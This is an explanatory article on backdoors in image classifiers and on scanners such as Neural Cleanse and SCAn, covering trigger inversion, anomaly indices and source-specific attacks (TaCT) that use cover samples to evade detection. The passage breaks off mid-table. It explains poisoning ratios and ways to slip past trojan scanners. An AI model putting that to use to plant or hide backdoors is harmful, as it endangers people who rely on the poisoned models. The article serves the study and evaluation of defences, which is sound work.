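# Source-specific backdoors and the trojan scanners that look for one anomalous label

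## How a label-outlier scanner looks for a backdoor

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9, a kind of traffic sign, or a person's name. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights. Training uses a large set of labelled images and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a model that a stranger has already trained.

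Either arrangement gives an outsider the chance to plant a backdoor, also called a trojan. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, a particular pattern or change to the image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly until somebody puts a certain sticker on a stop sign, and then it returns "speed limit". A yellow Post-it note worked as the sticker in the paper's experiments. A car that relies on the classifier might drive through the junction without stopping. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

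Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor mainly by poisoning the training data. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. Training on the full set then teaches the network both the ordinary task and the trigger. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, poisoning one image in ten gave a trigger that worked more than 99% of the time, according to Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Accuracy on untouched digits fell by only 0.17%.

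Because the drop in accuracy is so small, the usual acceptance test misses the backdoor. In that test, the buyer withholds some images from the trainer and measures the model's accuracy on them. None of those images carries the trigger, so the backdoored model passes. The attacker doesn't have to be the trainer. Guo and colleagues also describe an attacker who releases poisoned images on the internet and waits for somebody to collect them.

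### Universal and source-specific backdoors

If the sticker from the stop-sign example makes the classifier return "speed limit" for every kind of sign, the backdoor is universal (some papers say source-agnostic), and the trigger alone determines the output. If the sticker works on stop signs but not on yield signs, the backdoor is source-specific, and "stop" is its source class. The output then depends on both the trigger and what the picture shows. Papers also call such backdoors partial, label-specific or class-specific.

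With $K$ classes, an attacker can choose any number of source classes, from one to all $K-1$ classes other than the target. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) argued that a good defence should assume nothing about this number. The paper also gave a practical reason for attackers to choose few source classes when the trigger is visible, because the trigger has to look natural in the picture, and in many domains it is very hard to find an object that does so for every class.

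Most early research assumed that backdoors were universal. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) observed that most attacks and countermeasures dealt with this kind, and some papers built the assumption into their definitions. Guo and colleagues measure the attack success rate on triggered images from all classes except the target. A source-specific backdoor that works perfectly would score badly by that measure, so it makes more sense to count only images from the source classes when evaluating one. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the paper behind the best-known scanner, Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as having a trigger that sends arbitrary inputs to one target label.

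### What the defender can measure

Neural Cleanse is for a defender who has received a trained model and doesn't know whether to trust it. The defender has the model, a set of correctly labeled clean images, and enough computing power to run tests, but no access to any poisoned training images. The defender also doesn't know whether a trigger exists or, if it does, what it looks like and which label it leads to.

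The defender has no images containing the trigger, so searching images for a suspicious sticker won't work. Wang and colleagues also considered looking for unusual activity inside the network, but thought it too hard to do in a way that generalizes across networks. Instead, they measured how much an image must change before the classifier assigns it a particular label.

A single fixed overlay that makes a clean road-sign classifier label every sign "speed limit" has to hide much of each sign and supply something that resembles a speed-limit sign. If the classifier has a universal backdoor targeting that label, a small sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues describe such a backdoor as a shortcut from the regions of the other labels into the region of the target label.

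Write $\delta_{i\to t}$ for the smallest change that turns all images of class $i$ into class $t$ as far as the model is concerned, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the attacker's trigger. The trigger is itself a change that does the job, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. That gives the first observation:

$$\delta_{i\to t} \le |T_t|$$

If the trigger works on every class, the same bound holds for a single change that has to work on all of them at once, written $\delta_{\forall\to t}$. The second observation compares this quantity with its counterpart for the other labels:

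$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\ne t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left inequality follows almost from logic alone, allowing for the few images on which a real trigger fails. The right one rests on the empirical assumption that the attacker kept the trigger small and that a label without a backdoor is much harder to reach. If that assumption holds, a defender can estimate $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for each label and look for one value that is abnormally low.

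### Inverting a trigger for one label

Trigger inversion is the optimisation that produces the estimate. Wang and colleagues describe any possible trigger by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which fixes how far the pattern replaces the picture at that spot. Applying the trigger to an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$, where $i,j$ is the pixel's position and $c$ the colour channel:

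$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

The pattern completely covers the picture where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. An opaque sticker is a mask of ones inside the sticker's outline and zeros everywhere else. Real attacks of the time used only those two values. The scanner also allows values in between because gradient methods improve a solution in many small steps, which requires values that can change gradually.

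For a candidate target label $y_t$ the scanner then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the image with the trigger applied, $f$ is the model and $X$ is the set of clean images. The term $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large while the model gives the label $y_t$ a low probability. The term $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its values. For an opaque sticker that sum is simply the number of pixels covered, so a 4×4 square has size 16.

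The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. If it is too low, the trigger works but is larger than it needs to be, and if it is too high, the trigger is too small to work. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the optimisation so that the final trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to the label. The triggers must meet a common standard like this for their sizes to be comparable, because a mask that flips only half of the images can be much smaller than one that flips nearly all of them. The exact threshold had little effect on detection in their tests.

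The scanner repeats the procedure for every label, so a model with $N$ labels yields $N$ inverted triggers. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card. For the most complicated models, a full run could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of labels by trigger size on the face-recognition model settled after about ten iterations. They therefore stopped early and completed the optimization only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers, plus another 100 random labels to estimate the normal trigger size. This cut the total time to 1.3 hours with almost the same result.

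The optimisation produces a working inverted trigger even for clean labels, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows how this can happen on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the model predicted "airplane". The scanner could instead detect a backdoor by comparing the size of each label's trigger with the sizes of the others.

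### From trigger sizes to an anomaly index

To compare the sizes, the scanner takes their median and asks how far each size lies from it. The yardstick is the median absolute deviation, or MAD: the median of all those distances. For sizes $s_1,\dots,s_N$ the anomaly index of label $i$ is

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{med}_j\,|s_j - \operatorname{med}(s)|}$$

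The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. The scanner ignores unusually large triggers because they only mean that the label is hard to reach.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, A to J, and an attacker has given it a universal backdoor that leads to label A. Inversion yields these sizes:

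| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 12 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| Distance from median | 57 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Anomaly index | 7.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The median size is 69, halfway between 68 and 70. The ten distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 9, 11 and 57, so the MAD is 5. Label A's index is 57 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 7.7, and the scanner flags only A. With the other nine sizes unchanged, the scanner would have missed A's trigger at any size of 55 or more.

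The standard deviation would have worked less well than the MAD, because the outlier itself inflates it. The ten sizes have a mean of 64.3 and a standard deviation of 18.3, nearly all of it due to label A, so A lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. A has little effect on the MAD, which would have been 4 instead of 5 if A's trigger had been of size 69.

The index stops working when a model has very few labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that a two-class model always gets the same score. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. That distance is also the MAD, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and the model passes whatever the attacker has done.

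### How it fared on universal backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on six infected models. They poisoned four themselves, as in BadNets, for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two face-recognition tasks. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, which shapes the trigger to excite particular neurons; those triggers covered 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. The result held when the defender had only half of the test images and none of the training set.

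The scanner also flagged some uninfected labels. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the infected one and 23 others, and in one of the two borrowed models it raised one false alarm. Wang and colleagues considered this a minor problem because the extra labels were easier to reach than the rest and patching them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But someone who wants to know which label the attacker chose in the face-recognition model still has 24 candidates.

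An inverted trigger does not have to look like the original. For traffic signs, the scanner recovered a patch of size 14.7 in the right corner, close to the true square's size of 16. In the borrowed model with a square trigger, it found a trigger of size 311 in a different place from the attacker's, which had size 3,481. This is consistent with the first observation, because the attacker's trigger only sets an upper bound on the size, and the scanner can find any smaller change that also produces the target label.

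These results date from 2019 and come from networks of modest depth, and later tests have been less favourable. Qiu and colleagues kept to the scanner's assumptions, using a universal backdoor triggered by a small patch that covered 3.5% of the image. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four larger networks on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse told the two versions apart in only one of these eight settings. It flagged both versions in two settings and neither in the other five. They suspect that the more abstract features of deep networks make the inversion harder. *Pick your Poison* also reports that the optimisation can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves although a much better one exists, and then miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

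The method is still a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs it for 300 iterations per class with a fixed L1 weight and ranks the classes by a MAD-based score of mask size, much as Wang and colleagues did. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also searches through the labels but reverses the optimisation. It limits how much any pixel may change and looks for the change within that limit that pushes unrelated images most strongly towards each label.

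### What the comparison takes for granted

The second observation holds only if the trigger is small by the scanner's measure. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32×32 images of traffic signs, the scanner could no longer distinguish the infected label from the others once the square grew beyond 14×14. The limit depends on how hard it is to make the model output the clean labels. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, they could detect triggers that covered 39% of the image, but on handwritten digits only those that covered up to 18%.

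A trigger can also be large by this measure but hard for a person to see. *Checkerboard* (2026) spreads a faint pattern over the entire picture. The L1 penalty favours compact patches, so it steers the search away from such widespread patterns. The backdoored models scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a second image set, well under the threshold of 2.

Apart from size, the scanner relies on two premises about the classes. The first is that most labels are clean. The median and the MAD are meant to describe ordinary labels, but they no longer do if the attacker infects a large share of the labels. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't risk putting many backdoors in one model.

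The other premise is that the trigger works from every class. The "$\forall$" in the second observation expresses this premise, and the algorithm applies it by using an image set $X$ with pictures of all classes and requiring one small mask to flip more than 99% of them. Wang and colleagues knew that an attacker could break this premise by training a trigger that works only on chosen classes, and they expected their scanner to have trouble detecting such a trigger.

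## Targeted contamination: a trigger that works on one class only

An attacker who wants a sticker to work only on stop signs may need to do more than poison pictures of stop signs. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned images from only one class of GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and found that the trigger also worked on the other classes.

They stamped a small box on 200 images of one class, relabelled them as class 0 and added them to the training set, where they made up 0.5% of the images. The finished network sent 99.6% of the triggered images from the source class to class 0, as intended. But it did the same to 54.6% of triggered images counted over all classes. More poisoned images from the same class made the spread somewhat worse, and poisoned images from more classes made it much worse:

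| Poisoned images | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the target, all poison from one class | 54.6% | 56.7% | 59.9% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Sent to the target, 200 from each source class | 54.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 83.1% | 95.8% |

Every training image with the box has the label 0, so the rule "a box means class 0" fits the data, and it is simpler than "a box on this particular sign means class 0". Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting the trigger on random images that belonged to no class. The network assigned at least 98.7% of them to class 0, even when all the poison came from one class. The rate was lower for real signs, presumably because a real sign also contains evidence for its own label, which counts against class 0.

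### Cover samples

To keep the trigger from working on other classes, the attacker has to train the network on examples where the trigger doesn't change the label. Tang and colleagues call their version of the attack TaCT, for targeted contamination attack. It uses the same mislabelled images as before and adds cover samples, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

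The simple rule now gives the wrong answer on every cover sample, so training pushes the network away from it. A conditional rule fits all the data. It returns the target label when a picture of the source class contains the trigger, and otherwise ignores the trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a face-recognition system mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive when he presents the trigger, but still correctly recognises anyone else who presents it.

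A few cover samples are enough to limit the trigger to the source class. In the next table, only the share of cover samples changes. The mislabelled images all come from one source class and make up 2% of the training set. Leakage is the share of triggered images from non-source classes that also receive the target label.

| Cover samples (% of training set) | Leakage (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
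|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 97.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 96.9 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 97.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 96.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 97.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 97.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 97.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 97.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 98.0 |

GTSRB has 39,209 training images, so 0.1% is about 40 images. Without cover samples, a comparable amount of poison from one class had sent 60% to 63% of all triggered images to the target. That figure includes the source class, but one class in 43 changes it by only about a point. Adding about 40 correctly labelled images therefore cut the leakage from around 60% to 12%. Six times as many cut it to just below 5%, and adding more made no further difference.

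The backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean images, which stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, against 96.4% for a network without a backdoor. TaCT also requires no control over training. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies part of the training data and knows the network's architecture and training settings, but never touches the model. Cover samples are correctly labelled, so someone checking the training set by hand would find fault only with the mislabelled samples.

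### Why the target label stops standing out

The trigger of a universal backdoor sets an upper bound on the size that Neural Cleanse measures for the target label $t$, because it works on every class. For a source-specific backdoor, write $S$ for the set of source classes. The bound now holds only for each of those classes:

$$\delta_{i\to t} \le |T_t| \qquad \text{for } i \in S$$

For a class outside $S$, the trigger sets no limit at all. But the scanner never measures the change that one class needs. It measures $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, the smallest single change that moves all classes at once, and a change that moves all of them must move each of them. Hence

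$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\ge\; \max_{i\ne t}\, \delta_{i\to t}$$

The class that is hardest to move determines the minimum result the scanner can get. Unless the attacker happened to choose all the hardest classes as sources, that minimum is about the same as in a clean model.

In the earlier example of an invented classifier with labels A to J, the attacker planted a universal backdoor leading to A, and inversion found a trigger of size 12. If the same trigger worked only on images of class B, a search starting from class B alone would still find a change of size 12, but the other eight classes would be as far from A as they would be without a backdoor. If class E needs a change of size 55, no trigger that works on all nine classes can be smaller than 55, and the smallest one will probably be a little larger, say 58.

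| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 58 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| Anomaly index | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The median is still 69 and the MAD is still 5, so A's index drops from 7.7 to 11 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 1.5, and the scanner passes the model. Lowering the threshold to catch A would not help much, because the clean label J has the same index and nothing in the sizes distinguishes A from the other labels. The size of 12 still holds for the pair B and A, but the scanner computes only one number per label.

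In practice the scanner searches for a trigger that flips more than 99% of the images, not all of them. This still leaves little room to skip the difficult classes. With 43 classes of equal size, each holds 2.3% of the images, so skipping even one puts the search below its target.

### Neural Cleanse on 1,376 poisoned models

According to the derivation, a successful TaCT backdoor should leave the target label looking ordinary. To test this, Tang and colleagues took each of the 43 traffic-sign classes in turn as the target and trained 32 models, using four trigger patterns in eight positions each. Every training set contained 800 mislabelled images from one source class and 400 cover samples from two others. They then ran the original Neural Cleanse code with its usual threshold of 2.

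| | True target labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly index above 2 | 89 | 3,096 |
| Anomaly index of 2 or less | 1,287 | 54,696 |

The scanner found 89 of the 1,376 targets, a recall of 6.5%. Of the 3,185 labels it flagged, 2.8% were targets. Both figures are close to chance. The scanner flagged 5.4% of the uninfected labels, so a real target was about one percentage point more likely to be flagged than an uninfected label. Picking labels at random would find a target once in 43 times, or 2.3%.

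On average, the scanner flagged more than two labels in these models, nearly always the wrong ones. It was noisier than Wang and colleagues had described, since all their clean models stayed below the threshold. Depth does not explain the difference, because these models had only six convolutional layers and two dense ones, the same architecture that the Neural Cleanse paper had used for traffic signs. The networks on which Qiu and colleagues saw Neural Cleanse fail had 19 to 152 layers.

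The threshold of 2 isn't the problem either. Tang and colleagues also measured how many false alarms several detectors raised when their thresholds were set to catch 95% of the backdoors. They did this for both universal backdoors and TaCT, training 320 models of each kind on CIFAR-10.

| False alarms at 95% detection | GTSRB, universal | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
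| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

Against TaCT on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse does no better than flagging labels at random, which would give a false alarm rate of 95% at this setting. It raises 40 false alarms per model over the 42 clean labels. Even its result on universal backdoors is weaker than it looks, because a false alarm rate of 9.4% still means about four false alarms per model.

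The other three detectors examine images instead of searching for triggers, and they fail for a related reason. All three assume that the trigger dominates everything else in the picture, but cover samples train the network not to let it. SentiNet cuts out the part of a picture that decided its label and pastes it onto other pictures. If they all change to the same label, SentiNet treats the part as a trigger, but a TaCT trigger has no effect on pictures outside the source class. STRIP blends an incoming image with random others and flags it if the label stays the same, which again requires the trigger to determine the label whatever it is mixed with. Activation Clustering looks for two separate groups of images within each class.

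Knowing the source class lowers STRIP's false alarm rate, but less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues tested this by blending each image only with clean images from the true source class. At 95% detection, the false alarm rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on traffic signs and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that blending two pictures destroys some of the features that the backdoor's conditional rule depends on.

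They also ran ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons, on CIFAR-10. It had done about as well as their own defence on universal backdoors, but with TaCT it needed a false alarm rate of 64.3% to catch 95% of the backdoors, and 97.1% to catch 99%. Two methods that repair models instead of scanning them also had little effect. One lowered the average attack success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other lowered it from 98% to 92%.

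### How much leakage the scanner needs

Leaky triggers cover the range between a trigger that works on every class and one that works on a single class. The derivation is only a rough guide for them, because a leaky trigger flips some images from non-source classes and may push others closer to the target label without flipping them. A trigger for all classes then needs less additional change to flip the remaining images.

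An appendix to *Demon in the Variant* compares five backdoored models whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. As the share grew, the inverted trigger for the target label shrank relative to those for the other labels. At 50%, its size fell below the first quartile for the clean labels, and Tang and colleagues count it as an outlier at that share and above.

That standard is generous, because a quarter of the clean labels lie below the first quartile by definition, and an anomaly index above 2 usually requires a good deal more. With only five models, the 50% mark is not a reliable cutoff. The trend is expected, though, and it explains how the cover samples help the attacker. Without them, poison from one class leaves a trigger that works on 54.6% of all images, which is around the point where the target label begins to separate from the rest. A leakage of 5% is far below that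 point.

### A hidden trigger for one pair of classes

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, ran into the same weakness while trying to make a trigger that people cannot see. Steganography means hiding a message inside harmless-looking data, and digital pictures have plenty of room for one. A picture stores each colour value as eight bits. Changing the last bit moves the value by one step out of 256, which the eye doesn't notice.

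They wrote the word "Apple" 100 times into the image, starting with the last bit of each colour value. At eight bits per letter, the text takes up 4,000 bits. A 32×32 colour image has only 3,072 colour values, so the text runs over into the second-last bits, and no value changes by more than three steps.

Each trigger served one source class and one target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well for all 90 possible pairs. Results on handwritten digits were more uneven, and the worst pair, 2s to be classified as 6s, had a success rate of only 68%. The success rate for getting stop signs classified as speed limits was 92.6%. When Li and colleagues changed the labels in the same way but hid no text, success on the traffic signs stayed at or near zero, which shows that the network had learnt to respond to the hidden text.

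They then tried their own reimplementation of Neural Cleanse on GTSRB. Besides the hidden text, they used three triggers optimised to excite a chosen neuron while changing the image only slightly. Each of these three had a universal version, which targeted class 28, and a single-pair version, from class 4 to class 7.

| Trigger | Labels flagged, universal (target 28) | Labels flagged, one pair (target 7) |
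|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | not tested | 0, 1, 2 |
| Small overall change (L2) | 28 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Few changed pixels (L0) | 0, 28 | 0, 1 |
| Small change at any pixel (L∞) | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 |

The true target is among the flagged labels in every universal case and in none of the others, although the attacks on one pair succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. The row for few changed pixels is the most informative, because Neural Cleanse was designed to find triggers as small as 16 pixels and did find this one when it worked on every class. A text spread over the whole picture might escape a search for compact patches anyway, as the faint pattern in *Checkerboard* did.

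This is thin evidence by itself. Each entry describes one model, and the universal and one-pair versions differ in their target class and in the amount of poison. Li and colleagues used no cover samples and measured success only on the source class, so nobody knows how far their triggers leaked. The traffic-sign experiments with TaCT suggest the leakage may have been large. If so, the scanner missed even leaky triggers, which would fit the suspicion that the 50% mark is too generous. But the result is hard to dismiss when taken together with the 1,376 models.

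The scanner flagged the wrong labels instead of none, which matters to the defender. Labels 0 and 1 were flagged in all four one-pair models, which suggests that they are easy to reach on this network whatever the attacker does. A buyer who rejects every flagged model would have rejected these four for a bad reason, and would probably reject clean models for the same reason. A buyer who tries to repair the model would patch labels 0, 1 and 2 and leave the backdoor to label 7 in place.

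The scanner also assumes that most labels are clean. In the same paper, Li and colleagues violated this assumption by planting 43 triggers in one model, one for each label. Every label was then easy to reach, so none stood out. Across four such models, the highest anomaly index was 1.80.

### SCAn: looking for two populations in one class

Tang and colleagues propose a defence, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), that tests every class for a mixture of two populations instead of searching for triggers. The attack creates such a mixture in the target class, because the poisoned training set labels both genuine members of that class and triggered images from the source class with the target label.

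Some backdoor defenses cluster images by their representations. An image's representation is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces, from which the last layer computes the scores. With a universal backdoor, the representations of triggered images are well apart from those of genuine members of the target class, and ordinary clustering can separate the two groups. With targeted contamination (TaCT), the groups overlap when plotted in two dimensions. A clustering method that uses only images from the target class may then split them by something irrelevant, such as lighting.

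SCAn gets around this by learning from all the classes what irrelevant differences look like. It treats the representation $r$ of an image from class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is what the members of the class have in common, such as the features of one person's face. The variation $\varepsilon$ covers differences such as pose, expression and lighting. SCAn's central assumption is that variation follows the same distribution in every class, since people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. This lets SCAn estimate the distribution once, from a small set of clean images of many classes. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between splitting each representation into its two parts and re-estimating how widely the parts vary. The most important result is the matrix $S_\varepsilon$, which records how much the variation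 spreads in each direction.

Next, SCAn tries to divide each class in two. It assigns the images to two groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and moves every image to the group that it fits better. It repeats these steps until the groups settle. To decide which group an image fits, it measures along the direction

$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

The factor $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which images of any class vary a lot. The split therefore tends to follow differences that pose and lighting cannot explain, and a second identity would produce such differences.

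The last step asks whether two identities describe the class much better than one. For every image, SCAn compares the distance to the single class identity $\mu_t$ with the distance to the identity of its own group, $\mu_j$, and adds up the differences:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top} S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) \;-\; (r-\mu_j)^{\top} S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big]$$

Two identities usually fit a little better than one, even in a clean class, so the raw value of $J_t$ can't show whether a class is contaminated. SCAn instead computes how far each class's value lies from the median, in units of 1.4826 times the MAD. Neural Cleanse uses the same measure, but with a threshold of 2, whereas SCAn's is $e^2$, or about 7.4. SCAn still looks for one anomalous label, but it compares a different quantity across labels, one that TaCT does not hide.

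On the traffic signs, SCAn caught 99% of the TaCT targets while flagging 0.15% of the clean classes, or about one false alarm in 16 models. It raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10. It also worked on ImageNet photographs and on a face set with 647,608 classes, where the target's score exceeded those of the clean classes by orders of magnitude. A clean set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes once the attacker planted eight or more triggers for different targets.

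Tang and colleagues tried to beat their own defence, SCAn, by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, retraining the model and checking the score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics cards, the score had not dropped in any useful way. Other researchers later built an attack, CASSOCK, to defeat SCAn. The assumption about variation is a more basic weak point, because a clean class can also contain two populations. In the face set, classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones.

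SCAn has a more serious drawback for the buyer of a finished model, because it needs the poisoned images. The second population exists only in data that contain the trigger. Somebody who trains a model on collected pictures has those data and can run the test, but the buyer has only clean images, in which every class has one population. The buyer could run SCAn on incoming pictures after deploying the model, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect further ones, and by then a road-sign classifier could already have misread many signs.

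The comparison between 0.15% and 95.3% therefore makes SCAn look better than it should, since Neural Cleanse doesn't have access to the poisoned data. Activation Clustering has the same data as SCAn, so its 77.5% is the fairer comparison. SCAn works well for someone who trains the model, but it can't help the model buyers Neural Cleanse was meant for.

### Is the attack out of scope?

Defenders of the label-outlier scanners can reply that the designers never claimed to catch source-specific backdoors. Every security tool has a threat model, a statement of which attackers it is supposed to stop. Qiu and colleagues deliberately leave source-specific backdoors out of their evaluation so that they judge each scanner only by what its designers claimed. They say that most countermeasures, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, are ineffective against these backdoors.

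Testing a scanner only within its stated scope is sensible. Failure outside that scope doesn't show that the scanner is badly designed, but failure inside it, as with Neural Cleanse on deep networks, does count against the design. But this rule does little to help someone decide whether to trust a model, because an attacker can also read the threat model and choose a backdoor it leaves out.

Leaving TaCT out matters because the attack is easy to carry out and, for some attackers, worth the trouble. It takes a few hundred extra pictures at most, and the success rate on the source class stays around 97%. A universal trigger is better for an attacker who can't predict what the picture will show, or who wants anyone to be able to use it. But the attackers in the usual examples of backdoors don't need one. The attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign only needs it to work on stop signs, and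 the crooked administrator only needs the trigger to work on his own face. For both, a source-specific backdoor works as well as a universal one and also gets past the scanner.

Excluding source-specific backdoors is acceptable as long as the scan report states the exclusion. When Neural Cleanse passes a model, a buyer can conclude only that the search found no unusually small trigger that works on nearly every class, not that the model has no backdoor.

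Wang and colleagues proposed handling source-specific triggers by running more rounds of the same search, instead of relying on the exclusion. Tang and colleagues think they underestimated how much computation this would take.

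## Searching every pair of source and target classes

To detect source-specific backdoors, Wang and colleagues proposed running the same search on pictures from one source class at a time. For every ordered pair of source and target classes, the scanner looks for the smallest trigger that makes the model classify pictures of the source class as the target. The order matters because a change that makes the model classify a stop sign as a yield sign won't do the reverse. The usual outlier test then compares the trigger sizes and flags a pair instead of a label.

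In the hypothetical classifier with labels A to J, the trigger turns only B into A. A search with B as the source and A as the target would find a small trigger, of size 12 at most, that the per-label scan misses.

In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues test the modified scanner on only one model, an MNIST classifier with a backdoor planted for one pair of digits, and report that it detected the backdoor. They give no trigger sizes, anomaly index or count of false alarms, and they leave a detailed evaluation to future work. Yao (2020), one of the paper's co-authors, repeats the proposal and the MNIST test in the dissertation *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, but drops the paragraph on how much computation the search needs.

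This success doesn't conflict with the 6.5% recall that Tang and colleagues measured against TaCT. They ran the released code unmodified, so they tested only the per-label scan. Their result doesn't show whether a pair search would have found the backdoors. They object to pair search because of the computation it requires.

### The cost of 1.6 million searches

A model with $N$ classes has $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of source and target classes. Covering them all takes 90 searches for ten classes, 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs and 999,000 for 1,000 classes, while the per-label scan takes 10, 43 and 1,000. The face-recognition model with 1,283 labels has 1,644,806 pairs. At the 14.6 seconds that Wang and colleagues measured per label, searching every pair would take about 278 days on one graphics card, whereas the per-label scan took 5.2 hours.

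Stopping early saves too little time. Wang and colleagues needed 35 minutes for a shortened first pass over the 1,283 labels, and at that rate a first pass over the pairs would take about a month.

Both estimates assume that a search for one pair takes as long as a search for one label. The pair search may well be faster, because it processes fewer pictures and one class is usually easier to move to the target label than all of them. The time saved depends on how many pictures each search needs, and the experiments with a working pair detector give some idea of that number.

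### Halving the source classes

Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor from $N$ to $\log N$. For the face-recognition model, the search would then take roughly 54 hours instead of 278 days. They don't describe the algorithm, but the obvious version works on one target label at a time. It splits the other classes into two groups, inverts a trigger for each, then splits the group with the smaller trigger again. About ten rounds of halving would reduce 1,282 possible source classes to one.

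Tang and colleagues object that this can't work against TaCT, so the computation needed goes back to $N^2$. Their brief argument rests on the 6.5% recall. If a search over all classes nearly always misses the trigger, its result can't guide the algorithm.

The invented classifier shows what goes wrong. Suppose the nine other classes need changes of these sizes to become A:

| Source class | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
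|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to A | 12 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 44 | 50 | 48 | 43 | 52 |

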